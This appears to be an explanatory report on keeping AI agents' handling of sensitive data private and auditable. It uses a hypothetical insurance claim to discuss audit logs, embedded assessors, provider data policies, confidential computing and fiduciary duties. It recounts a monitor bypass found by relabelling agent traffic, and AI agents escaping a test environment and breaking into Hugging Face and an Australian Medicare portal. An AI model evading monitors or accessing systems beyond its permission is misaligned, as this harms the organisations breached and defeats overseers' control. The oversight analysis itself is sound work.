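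A stricter rule is to refuse any access that the software can't record. Jing tested his system with deliberate faults, such as a log it couldn't write to, and it stopped safely in 87.5% of the tests. Under this rule, a slow log slows the agent. With 50,000 lines in the log, finding a newly issued approval took 164 milliseconds until Jing changed the search to start from the end of the file, which cut the time to under one millisecond. Finding the oldest record still took 228 milliseconds, and Jing warns that an attacker could slow the system by asking for very old approvals.

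Gaps also arise when a company records only one route to the data. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in March 2026, a staff member of METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Changing one setting could give an agent's traffic a different label and let it bypass the monitors entirely. METR also found that calls by sub-agents went unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so a customer reading the logs would probably have missed it.

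Outsiders can find some gaps by comparing two parties' records of the same events. If the bank's log has six requests from the assistant and the developer's log has five, one is missing from the developer's. The bank has no reason to hide the request, and the developer can't edit the bank's log. But this works only when data passes between parties. When the developer copies a letter from one of its own servers to another, no second party has a record to compare.

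### How many records to check

A reviewer can rarely read a whole log. Suppose it contains 10,000 accesses, of which 20 were improper, and an auditor reads a random sample of 200. Each improper access has a 2% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − 200/10,000)²⁰ = 1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33

The auditor will therefore miss all 20 about two times in three. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor has to sample about 1,400 records.

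| Improper accesses among 10,000 | Chance of finding one in a sample of 200 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 33% | About 1,400 |
| 100 | 87% | About 300 |

A modest random sample will expose repeated misuse, such as the developer reading thousands of customers' letters for advertising. But the auditor would have to read almost everything to find a single incident, such as one employee looking up an acquaintance's diagnosis.

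The log's other fields can narrow the search. If 500 of the 10,000 accesses took place when the user had no open task, and all 20 improper ones are among them, the auditor needs to check only about 70 records from that group for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An employee who knows which group the auditor checks can wait until a task is open, so it makes sense to draw some of the sample at random from the whole log.

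These figures assume that the auditor recognises every improper access they review. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 200 drops from 33% to 18%. If the developer leaves the 20 improper accesses out of the log, the chance is zero even if the auditor reads every line.

### Keeping the log itself confidential

An audit log can reveal confidential information even if it leaves out the contents of the documents the assistant reads. The entry "read a letter from the divorce lawyer" reveals a divorce, and a full log of the assistant's work would list the claimant's doctors, bank, lawyer and insurer, with the dates of each contact. The log should therefore have the same protection as the records themselves. Copying whole documents into it creates another place they can be stolen from.

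Different readers need different parts of the log. The claimant should see all entries about their own data, and the clinic should see all entries about its own records. The developer's security staff can usually find a fault from the operation, decision and time, without seeing names. An auditor may need full entries, but only for the sample being audited. The system should also record each time someone reads the log, because otherwise readers could use it to browse private information unobserved.

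Replacing a sensitive value with its hash doesn't always hide it. An outsider can identify a diagnosis code without reversing its hash, by hashing every code in the medical catalogue and finding the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random number, called a salt, to the value before hashing and to store the salt separately. Someone who has only the hash then can't test guesses, but an auditor who receives the salt can still confirm that the entry refers to the surgeon's letter.

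Salts also help with deletion. If the chain contains only salted hashes and the readable entries are stored elsewhere, the developer can delete an old entry and its salt without breaking the chain. The remaining hash proves that the entry existed but no longer reveals its contents. The log has to last at least as long as someone might dispute the claim, but keeping it longer gives a thief more time to steal it. The retention period should be fixed in advance, because a developer that alone decided when to delete entries could discard inconvenient ones.

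### Internal audit, embedded assessors and users

Three kinds of reviewer could check the insurance assistant's log.

| Reviewer | Answers to | What it can examine | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit | The developer's board | Potentially all of the developer's systems | Misuse that the board itself wants |
| Embedded assessor | An outside organisation, under an agreement with the developer | Systems within the agreed scope | User data, if the agreement doesn't include it |
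| User | Nobody | Entries about their own data | Entries the developer leaves out, and patterns across users |

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a standard practice in listed companies and banks that AI developers could adopt. The auditors report directly to the board, so the managers they examine can't suppress their findings. One kind of review the paper discusses tests access controls and logging in live systems, including whether the logs capture the events they should. Ordinary IT auditors have most of the skills for this, and the results stay valid longer than those of model tests because logging changes more slowly than models do.

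An internal audit that reports to the board would be a sensible way to catch an employee who reads customers' letters. But the proposal by Gomez and colleagues focuses on catastrophic risks such as weapons development and model theft, not on customers' records. Such an audit also can't stop the board itself from approving the use of diagnoses for advertising. Hiring an outside firm makes the audit more independent, but it also shows sensitive information to more people. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

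Embedded assessors are outsiders who work within a company, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. METR's three weeks at Anthropic were the first such assessment of a leading AI developer, according to Charnock and colleagues. The second followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first proved too limited, but they couldn't question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. They had so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

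In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to make outside evaluators' access to the company permanent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Part of Amodei's argument was that a company's own reports may be incomplete. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes him admitting that, in Anthropic's long published risk reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

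The plans barely cover users' data. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors examine at least the monitoring and restriction of internal agents and the alignment of models (whether they pursue the goals their developer intends). Their list of possible extensions includes the protection of model weights, training practices and governance, but not whether the company reads or reuses customers' records. Personal data comes up mainly as something to remove from documents before an assessor sees them. Removing it protects users' privacy, but could also delete the fields that would show whose letter an employee had opened.

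The reports that AI companies write for regulators have a similar focus. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want companies to disclose how many people have each level of access and how the company logs and monitors them. But they are concerned with sabotage of AI research, catastrophic misuse and theft of the model. A company could make these disclosures accurately without revealing whether an employee had opened the surgeon's letter.

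An agreement could also cover user data. Amodei wants assessors to check whether companies follow the practices they claim to, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. If the insurance assistant's developer has promised not to use medical letters for advertising, an assessor could test that promise by searching the logs for advertising programs that read the letters. The search could run on the company's machines and return only counts, so the assessor wouldn't have to read anyone's letter.

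Embedded assessors are only partly independent of the developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter and keep control of the text, while the developer could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings. In practice, however, OpenAI could redact almost any non-public information from the Hugging Face report. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, a developer that dislikes the findings can also decline to renew it.

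The claimant has an advantage over both kinds of professional because they know that a knee claim doesn't involve the divorce lawyer. They would recognise a single wrong entry that an auditor with a sample of 200 would probably never see. If they got an alert when an employee opened a letter, they wouldn't need to read the log. But the claimant sees only what the developer's software displays, and a Merkle proof confirms that an entry is genuine, not that the list is complete. The bank's own record of the assistant's requests is a better source for the data it covers, because the developer doesn't write it.

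### The Medicare portal case

In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Nobody had granted the agent access to the files, so the case differs from one in which an assistant misuses a permission. It shows how long it can take to discover a breach and then warn the organisation affected. The dates below come mainly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released by the Australian parliament.

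| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the weakness exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows | 92 |

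TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the access to 18 June and its discovery to 11 August, probably because of the time difference with the United States.

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to detect that its agent had accessed an Australian government health portal. It found the access while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review would have come too late if OpenAI had deleted its records of those runs after 30 days. Services Australia had not noticed the access on its own. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

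OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the agency. It sent its message to an address for tip-offs from the public, where the message sat for almost 36 hours. Better logs would have shortened the first delay but not the second, because a company that finds evidence against itself still has to decide to share it. Until the company shares the evidence, finding it doesn't make anyone more likely to hold the company to account.

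The agent obtained public and non-public data. In its email, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file on the server. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, or had deleted anything. The Australian government said in September that it didn't believe the agent had accessed personal information, although its investigation was continuing and three other government bodies might have been affected.

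OpenAI's finding depends on its records of what the agent did, which outsiders can't easily check. A statement by Richard Marles, then Australia's acting prime minister, gives a stronger reason to think that no patient's file leaked, because it concerns what the government stored on the portal and doesn't rely on OpenAI's logs. He said the portal held only aggregated statistics, with no personal medical or bank details, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian report based on Reuters.

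An embedded assessor might have found the access sooner, but wouldn't necessarily have told Services Australia. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors take serious findings to a senior employee of the developer and, if necessary, to its board. They would later add a route to a government body for particularly serious cases that the company fails to resolve. Without that route, OpenAI would still have decided whether to warn the agency, at least until the assessor's next quarterly report.

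## Limiting what the developer itself can read

An audit can show that one of the developer's engineers opened the surgeon's letter, but by then the engineer has read it. To prevent this, the developer would need a system in which the assistant can use the letter but the staff can't read it. With most consumer chatbots, the provider can read what users type, and its policies allow it to use that text in several ways.

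### What five providers allow themselves to do

In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, law professor Christakis (2026) compared the published rules of five consumer chatbots, using privacy policies, help pages and settings screens he collected between 1 and 23 February 2026.

| Service | Training on chats by default | How long reviewed or flagged chats last | Ads in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
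| ChatGPT | Yes | No separate period given | US test on the two cheapest plans |
| Gemini | Yes, while the service saves activity | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the chat | None |
| Claude | Yes, since September 2025 | Flagged chats up to two years, their safety scores up to seven | None |
| Grok | Yes | No separate period given | None disclosed |
| DeepSeek | The policy allows it, but the default is unclear | Not specified | None disclosed |

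Users could opt out of training, but the setting often had side effects or exceptions. In Gemini, opting out also stopped the service from saving chats, so users who wanted to return to old conversations had to allow training. Claude users who allowed training also let Anthropic keep their data for up to five years instead of 30 days, unless they deleted the conversation. With ChatGPT and Grok, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down could make a whole conversation available for training even if the user had opted out. A claimant who rated a summary of the surgeon's letter could therefore have made the letter available for training too.

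All five providers reserved the right to let people read some chats, for purposes such as safety, quality and support. Only Gemini displayed a prominent warning not to enter "any data you wouldn't want a reviewer to see". Google and Anthropic said they separate a chat from the user's account before review, but a surgeon's letter in the chat still contains the patient's name unless a filter removes it. Tom's Guide reported that OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations.

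By default, OpenAI's advertising test let the company choose ads using past chats and stored memories as well as the current conversation. OpenAI promised that advertisers would receive only aggregate figures and that ads would not appear next to health topics. Christakis found no clear promise to keep health data out of advertising profiles.

The five providers also said they don't sell personal data. They do share it with vendors, such as cloud hosts and support services, which normally may use it only on the provider's instructions. Christakis objects only to how little users learn about this sharing, since policies rarely name the vendors that can read the text of a chat. Gemini can also pass data to other Google services, which then handle it under Google's general privacy policy.

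The study shows what the policies permitted, not what the companies did. It also leaves out business products and agents, although an agent may have access to more data than a chatbot. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across the apps a user connects, according to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

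Some new privacy features don't limit the provider. In October, OpenAI let ChatGPT users lock chosen chats with a PIN, which keeps them out of the visible history and search. This protects the claimant from someone who picks up their phone, but Tronco (2026) points out in *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* that it doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chats or uses them for training.

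### Why providers want access

Providers have legitimate reasons to examine some conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that harmful intentions may become clear only across several interactions, such as when someone keeps probing a model's safeguards or coordinates several accounts. An agent can also go wrong gradually over a long task, for example by continuing after its user has told it to stop.

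Engineers need user data to fix faults. If the assistant mistakenly attaches a blood test letter to a knee claim, an engineer may need the same documents to reproduce the error.

The law may also require a provider to keep data. In May 2025 a US federal court ordered OpenAI to retain even temporary and deleted chats, according to Axios' *OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats* (2025). US law also requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material. OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review even when they come from business customers whose other data it deletes after each request.

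These reasons justify access only to particular records. The engineer could ask the claimant for the two letters involved. Barczentewicz adds in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption* that nobody can legally force a company to hand over data it cannot access.

### Keys that the customer holds

Many online services encrypt stored files but also hold the keys, so they can still read the files. If the claimant's phone holds the only key, the developer can store the surgeon's letter but can't read it. Deleting the key also makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including backups the claimant doesn't know about.

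OpenAI said in August that it was developing this kind of storage for business customers, and that its staff would have no copy of the keys. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards keep the records in the customer's cloud account, under the customer's keys, according to iFeng's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026), a Chinese news report. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage and data transfer.

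Encryption protects the letter only while it is stored. The model needs readable text to find the date of the operation, and anyone who controls the server at that moment may be able to copy that text. Messaging apps avoid this problem because the company only carries encrypted messages between two people. Axios notes that a chatbot provider is often one end of the conversation, and that features such as long-term memory depend on the provider's access to it.

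### Approval before staff can look

Some cloud companies let business customers approve each occasion on which support staff see their data. For the insurance assistant, it could work like this:

1. The claimant reports that the assistant attached the wrong letter.
2. An engineer requests access to the records of that task and gives the number of the fault report.
3. The claimant's phone shows which documents the engineer wants to see, why and for how long.
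4. If the claimant agrees, the system opens those documents to the engineer for an hour and logs the access.

If only the developer's support software enforces this rule, a database administrator may be able to bypass it. The control is stronger when the claimant also holds the key. The phone can then decrypt just the two letters and send them to the engineer, and the developer has no other way to read the stored copies. The engineer could still photograph the screen or remember what the letters said.

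The method also works badly for investigating misuse. Someone using the assistant to commit fraud will refuse access, and the request would alert them to the investigation.

### Processing on the user's own device

If the model runs on the claimant's phone, the letter can stay there. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2024), a study of AI assistants in encrypted messaging apps, recommends processing content on the device whenever possible. If content has to go elsewhere, the paper recommends that no third party be able to see or use it, and that the system use it only for that user's requests. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues consider training shared models on such content incompatible with end-to-end encryption. EFF, a digital rights organisation, argues that AI built into a device should access encrypted conversations only if the user opts in.

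Christakis observes that running a model locally prevents the provider from using people's data for training or advertising, having humans review it, or sharing it with vendors. But local models are usually smaller and less capable, often lack memory and tool use, and require hardware and skills that most people don't have.

The claimant could use a small model on the phone to find the date of the operation and the item numbers on the bill, then have a larger hosted model use them to complete the form. The developer would learn that the claimant had an operation, but not what else the surgeon wrote.

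This protection also depends on the app that runs the local model. A later version could process the letter on the phone and then upload it anyway. To prevent that, the operating system or another program outside the developer's control would have to block the upload.

### Confidential computing and remote attestation

Large models usually need powerful servers. Confidential computing protects data while a server processes it, by running the software in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area whose memory the rest of the machine can't read. The online essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that even a provider with full administrator rights over the server is supposed to have no access to the data. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) compares the environment to a vault built into the processors.

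The claimant can't see whether a distant server really has such a vault or what software is inside it. Remote attestation gives the claimant's phone a way to check:

1. When the server starts, its hardware calculates a hash of the software that will handle the letter. This hash is called the measurement.
2. The protected software creates a pair of keys. The public key can encrypt data for it, and only the private key, which stays inside the environment, can decrypt that data.
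3. The phone sends the server a random number.
4. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement, the public key and the random number. It uses a signing key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
5. The phone checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report. It then looks for the measurement on a public list of approved software.
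6. If everything matches, the phone encrypts the letter with a new key, encrypts that key with the server's public key and sends both.
7. The protected software decrypts the letter, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes its copies.

The table shows how this would work for three versions of the server software, with invented and shortened measurements.

| Software on the server | Measurement | On the public list | Result |
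|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12, as published | 5b20 | Yes | The phone releases the key |
| Version 12, secretly changed to copy every letter | d913 | No | The phone sends nothing |
| Version 13, published with the same copying function | 08fe | Yes | The phone releases the key |

Attestation proves which software is running, so it stops the developer from changing the software secretly. It doesn't prove that the software is harmless, so someone has to inspect version 13 before phones accept it. Like a transparency log, a public list makes it hard for the developer to show the claimant one version and the auditors another. But if the developer publishes only the measurement, outsiders will know that the software has changed without being able to find out what it does.

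### What companies offer

Apple has run the best-known system, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024. It handles requests to Apple's AI features, Apple Intelligence, when they need more computing power than the user's device has. Christakis, in *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, reports that Apple designed the servers to use data only for the user's request, without storing it afterwards or making it accessible to Apple. Apple also lets outsiders inspect the server software. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open system of this kind, calls Apple's design the current state of the art.

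Apple makes the phone, the server chips and the software on both. A user who distrusts Apple therefore depends on outside researchers noticing a harmful change.

Meta introduced Private Processing for WhatsApp in 2025 to let people use AI on their messages without Meta or WhatsApp being able to read them. It relies on security features in AMD and Nvidia hardware, so Meta can't fake the hardware's signature without defeating another company's protections. However, Meta still writes the software that runs on that hardware.

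Google's equivalent is Private AI Compute. According to *OpenPcc*, Google has released neither the source code nor the finished program for inspection, which makes its privacy claims difficult to verify. A phone may be able to confirm that a server runs Google's approved software, but without the code or the program, researchers can't check what that software does with a user's data.

OpenAI began testing private inference in November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that a small group of business customers can try a service that keeps prompts and answers encrypted on isolated, attested hardware. OpenAI hasn't announced a date for wider release, according to iXBT's Russian-language report *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов* (2026).

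Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* sketches a similar design, but *OpenPcc* notes that it came without an implementation others could deploy. Anthropic offers businesses Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in a beta version by late November according to iXBT. These give the customer control over stored records, which is different from hiding the text while the model processes it. OpenAI's test and Anthropic's beta are both for businesses, so neither would help an individual with an insurance claim.

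Developers also have their own reasons to use this hardware. Red Hat stresses that it can keep a company's model secret from whoever operates the servers, and Anthropic's design is meant to keep both the model and the data confidential. A developer could therefore use confidential computing to protect its model from theft without giving users any way to verify what happens to their letters. A claimant should ask whether their own device checks the server before sending anything.

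### Where the protection can fail

Hardware protections can fail, particularly against someone with physical access. An attacker who connects equipment to a server's memory may be able to read data or extract the key that signs the reports. With that key, the attacker could sign a false measurement for any software, and the claimant's phone would accept it. The developer often owns the servers or rents them from a partner, so physical security depends partly on the companies the user wants protection from. Outside inspection of the data centre would help. Sending requests to servers at random would also help, because nobody could then direct one person's letters to a machine they had tampered with.

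Side channels reveal information without breaking the encryption. An observer might infer something from the length of a reply, the time it took or the way the processor used its memory. Knodel and colleagues point out that even end-to-end encryption doesn't hide who communicates with whom, or when. If the assistant contacts an orthopaedic clinic and then a health insurer, an observer who can't read the messages can still guess that the user is making a claim. Padding messages to a standard length and sending them through an independent relay would hide some of this, but would also slow communication.

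The developer could deliberately remove the protection through a software update. Barczentewicz warns that a government could also order a provider to undermine its own safeguards for future conversations. A public list makes such an update visible, but the claimant may already have sent the letter before a researcher raises the alarm. The phone could instead require a second signature from an independent reviewer before it accepts new server software. The same rule would have to cover the app on the phone, because a developer that can update the app without that signature can remove the check.

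Urgent security fixes make this harder. If the reviewer needs two weeks and the old version has a serious flaw, the phone has to keep using the flawed version, accept an unreviewed one or stop working until the review is finished. An emergency exception would keep the service running, but the developer might decide for itself what counts as an emergency.

Agents have a further weakness because they consist of more than a model. If the model runs in the protected environment but the harness runs on an ordinary server, the developer can read the letter on that server. The harness, the memory and the tool credentials would all need the same protection as the model. Even then, the tools send data out, and protection on the developer's servers cannot cover the insurer's copy of the letter.

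### Christakis's Sealed Mode

Christakis proposes that chatbot providers offer a clearly labelled Sealed Mode for sensitive subjects, starting with health. Like a temporary chat, it would keep a conversation out of the user's history, but it would also restrict what the company's staff and systems can do with the conversation. He cites a 2024 survey in which 45% of Americans thought chatbot companies should never store health information, and another in which 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss medical topics with it.

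The proposal is for chatbots, so applying it to an agent extends it. The table shows how the proposal's six default protections would apply to the knee claim.

| Protection | Benefit for the claimant | Difficulty for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| No training on sealed chats | The surgeon's letter doesn't become training material | The safety exceptions need exact limits |
| A separate health profile | The assistant can remember the operation without using it to book a hotel | The claim also needs bank and insurance records |
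| No advertising | The diagnosis doesn't influence which ads appear | Other companies that receive the claim have their own policies |
| Short retention | The developer soon deletes the letter | The insurer may dispute the claim months later |
| Little human review | No reviewer reads the chat as part of a random sample | A serious alert may still lead to a review |
| Strict, logged staff access | An engineer needs a reason and a time limit | The developer may run the log itself |

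Retention is the easiest problem to solve, because the claimant's phone could keep an encrypted copy of the records after the developer deletes its own. The limits on subject matter are harder. Christakis suggests that Sealed Mode answer only questions about health and wellbeing, to discourage people from using it to hide abuse. An insurance claim also involves bank payments and policy terms, so a strict filter would block part of the work. A sealed mode for agents might work better if it were limited by task and permitted recipients rather than by topic.

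A developer could introduce all six protections as company rules and later change them. Christakis therefore wants technical limits as well, such as encryption on the user's device and confidential computing, though he doesn't prescribe one design. He also considers some independent verification essential, which could range from a voluntary technical standard to certification by a regulator. He thinks a company's own declaration would be the quickest option to introduce but the hardest to check.

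These additions would make it hard for the developer's staff to read the letter and would prevent the developer from quietly removing the protection. Sealed Mode would still reduce routine exposure without them, but the claimant would have to trust the developer's claim that it did.

### Looking for misuse without reading the data

A system that hides the surgeon's letter would also hide a plan for a cyberattack. The case for monitoring is that a provider can't stop a pattern of abuse it can't see. OpenAI says that to use some recent advanced models, customers had to let the provider retain sensitive content for this purpose. Many organisations object because retention conflicts with their own security duties or with promises to the people they serve. A hospital may be unable to accept such terms even if it trusts the provider's staff.

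OpenAI limits its own access through Private Safety Processing, which began rolling out in September 2026, according to iXBT. Automated software examines related interactions together, either in the customer's own storage or in OpenAI's storage under the customer's keys. If it finds a possible risk, OpenAI learns only the category and severity of the alert. The customer gets the full alert and can share the content with OpenAI to appeal or to help an investigation. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali of OpenAI, argues that providers don't always need broad access to user data to make a service safe, and that better privacy technology can also improve safety.

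Much depends on how often the software is wrong. When OpenAI previewed the system, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted that the company had given few details, including about false alarms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a million conversations are dangerous and the software detects 90% of them. If it also flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 8% of alerts would be correct, and OpenAI couldn't tell which ones without asking customers for the content.

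Asking the customer works well when an employee misuses a company's account, because the company can investigate. This arrangement is hard to extend to an individual user such as the insurance claimant, who would be investigating themselves. A guilty user would have good reason to keep the content sealed, and an innocent one might have to reveal a medical conversation to get their account back.

Alerts can also reveal private information. With 16 categories and four levels of severity (again invented numbers), there are 64 possible alerts, so each carries up to log₂ 64 = 6 bits. That is far too little to reproduce the surgeon's letter, but one bit is enough to reveal whether someone has a particular diagnosis. A developer that could add categories freely could use the safety system to search users' data for advertisers. Knodel and colleagues apply a stricter standard to encrypted messaging,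 under which outsiders may not learn anything derived from a message's content. Any alert based on that content would violate this standard.

A sensible compromise would limit scanning to a short, fixed list of serious categories and include the scanning rules in the software that attestation covers. Outsiders could then see if the developer added "knee surgery" to the list. However, criminals could study published rules to evade them. The developer could instead show the rules only to independent reviewers, but the claimant would then have to trust the reviewers.

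Past incidents show why records matter, but they don't settle how much user data a provider should see. OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal by reviewing old runs of its own tests, and sealing the claimant's letters would not have prevented the discovery. An agent that went wrong while working for a customer would be harder to investigate, especially if the customer held the only readable records and hadn't noticed anything.

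### Steering inside a sealed system

Suppose every protection works and nobody at the developer can read the claimant's letters. The claimant asks the assistant for a physiotherapist, and it recommends a clinic that pays the developer for referrals. The developer can arrange this without seeing the conversation, because it trained the model and wrote the system prompt in advance.

Attestation could expose some of this steering. If the developer published the system prompt and included it in the measurement, anyone could check the prompt for an instruction to favour particular clinics. A preference learned in training would be harder to find, because it would lie in the billions of numbers that make up the model. A measurement can confirm that those numbers have not changed, but not whether they make the model favour particular clinics.

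If conversations are sealed from the developer, it can be harder to detect an assistant that steers users towards businesses that pay for referrals. An auditor can't compare thousands of real recommendations if nobody outside the protected environment can read them. Researchers would have to use test accounts or ask users to donate their conversations. The payments could provide other evidence, since a clinic that pays for referrals needs some way to count them. If the assistant attaches a referral code to the booking, the clinic and the developer both learn that one of the assistant's users needed physiotherapy, even though the letter that led to the booking is still encrypted.

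## Legal duties on those who run the agent

A developer can choose whether to encrypt the claimant's letters, admit an auditor or let an outside company approve disclosures, and it can drop these safeguards later when they become expensive. The law can require them, but a legal duty helps the claimant only if it applies to the developer and somebody can prove a breach.

### What a human agent would owe

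Suppose the claimant hires a human adviser to handle the claim. Agency law, which governs acting on someone else's behalf, gives the adviser duties even if the contract doesn't mention them. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser to put the claimant's interests first, so they may not take a secret fee for referring the claimant to a physiotherapist. The duty of obedience requires them to stay within their authority and follow lawful instructions. An adviser with authority only to file the claim may not settle it. The duty of confidentiality bars them from using the surgeon's letter for their own purposes. If the adviser breaks one of these duties, a court can order them to compensate the claimant and, often, to hand over what they gained.

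Software can't owe these duties because, as Genasci Smith and colleagues explain, the law treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it. An AI agent isn't a legal person and has no assets to pay a claimant who wins in court. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* argues that the duty of loyalty can fall on the companies that design and deploy a conversational agent. It answers the objection that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer or a stove by arguing that such an agent, unlike most tools, acts as an adviser.

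Courts are unlikely to place that duty on the companies without new legislation. Genasci Smith and colleagues write that an agency relationship requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions. The claimant can tell the assistant to file a claim, but can't tell the company how to train the model or what to write in the system prompt. Agency law therefore probably doesn't protect the claimant, even though this lack of control is the main reason they need protection.

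### The Stanford proposal

In their August 2026 brief, Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore use agency law as a template for a new statute. The duty of loyalty would apply both to the company that trained the model and to the company that offers the agent to users. It would have at least four parts:

1. The companies disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee from a physiotherapy clinic.
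2. They don't let the agent steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the users' interests. The brief's example is a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel without mentioning cheaper, better-reviewed ones.
3. They use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions. Advertising, model training and any other use require informed consent.
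4. They get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas that the statute lists, such as financial services.

They argue that disclosure alone would not be enough, because it helps only people who have the time and skill to evaluate it and who could go elsewhere. The claimant also never sees the options that the agent rejected.

The duty would cover only what a user has delegated to the agent. Genasci Smith and colleagues take this limit from the US law on employee pension and benefit plans, which makes a company a fiduciary, legally bound to act in another's interest, only to the extent that it performs certain functions. They would apply the duty first in healthcare and finance.

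The proposal doesn't specify who should operate the controls. If the developer collects the consent in parts 3 and 4 through its own app, it can still word the request in its own favour.

### When the conflict itself is the breach

*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* argues for a similar duty on different grounds. It argues that a company takes on fiduciary duties when it undertakes to act in the user's interest and the user reasonably relies on this. A developer can make this undertaking without a contract, by designing an assistant that appears attentive to the user's interests and invites them to rely on it. On this account, a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information already meets the test, while a tool for a single session may not. The argument is philosophical and doesn't bind courts.

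The paper is stricter than the Stanford proposal about conflicts of interest. A trustee who invests a trust's money in a business from which she personally profits breaches her duty even if the investment succeeds, because her own interest may have influenced the decision. Suppose the assistant recommends a physiotherapist who pays the developer and is also the best one nearby. The Stanford proposal would probably allow this if the developer disclosed the fee, since the claimant got a good recommendation. Under the paper's account, the developer is in breach unless it has dealt with the conflict.

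The developer must eliminate a conflict of interest if it can, for instance by refusing referral fees. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict so that it doesn't influence decisions. If that also fails, the developer must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

The paper proposes four ways to neutralise a conflict:

- separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design features affecting users
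- have independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests
- keep an audit trail of the reasons for such decisions
- make identifiable people responsible for them

These measures turn separation of duties and audit trails into obligations to the user. But the teams all work for the same company, so the measures would bind its board only if the independent reviewers could publish their findings or report to a regulator.

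The conflict may also be harder to neutralise than in finance. A financial adviser's commission is separate from the advice, so a firm can change one and keep the other. But if a developer trains a model to increase engagement, the commercial interest becomes part of how the model gives advice. The paper acknowledges that the two are hard to separate with current methods. In its view, loyalty requires optimising for signals that track real benefit to users, while optimising for measures tied to retention or revenue creates the conflict.

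The paper's duty of care creates a problem for privacy because it requires developers to monitor users as a group for harms too gradual for any one person to notice, such as growing emotional dependence. This would be hard for a developer that can't read conversations. The paper acknowledges that such monitoring gives the developer more power over users, but it doesn't resolve the conflict with sealed systems like those that keep the surgeon's letter from staff.

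### Shareholders, other people and hidden breaches

Proposals to give technology companies fiduciary duties predate AI agents. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) recounts Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain's proposal that digital platforms serve users under constraints like those on doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company's directors also owe duties to its shareholders. If the company makes its money by exploiting users' data, its directors can't be loyal to both users and shareholders.

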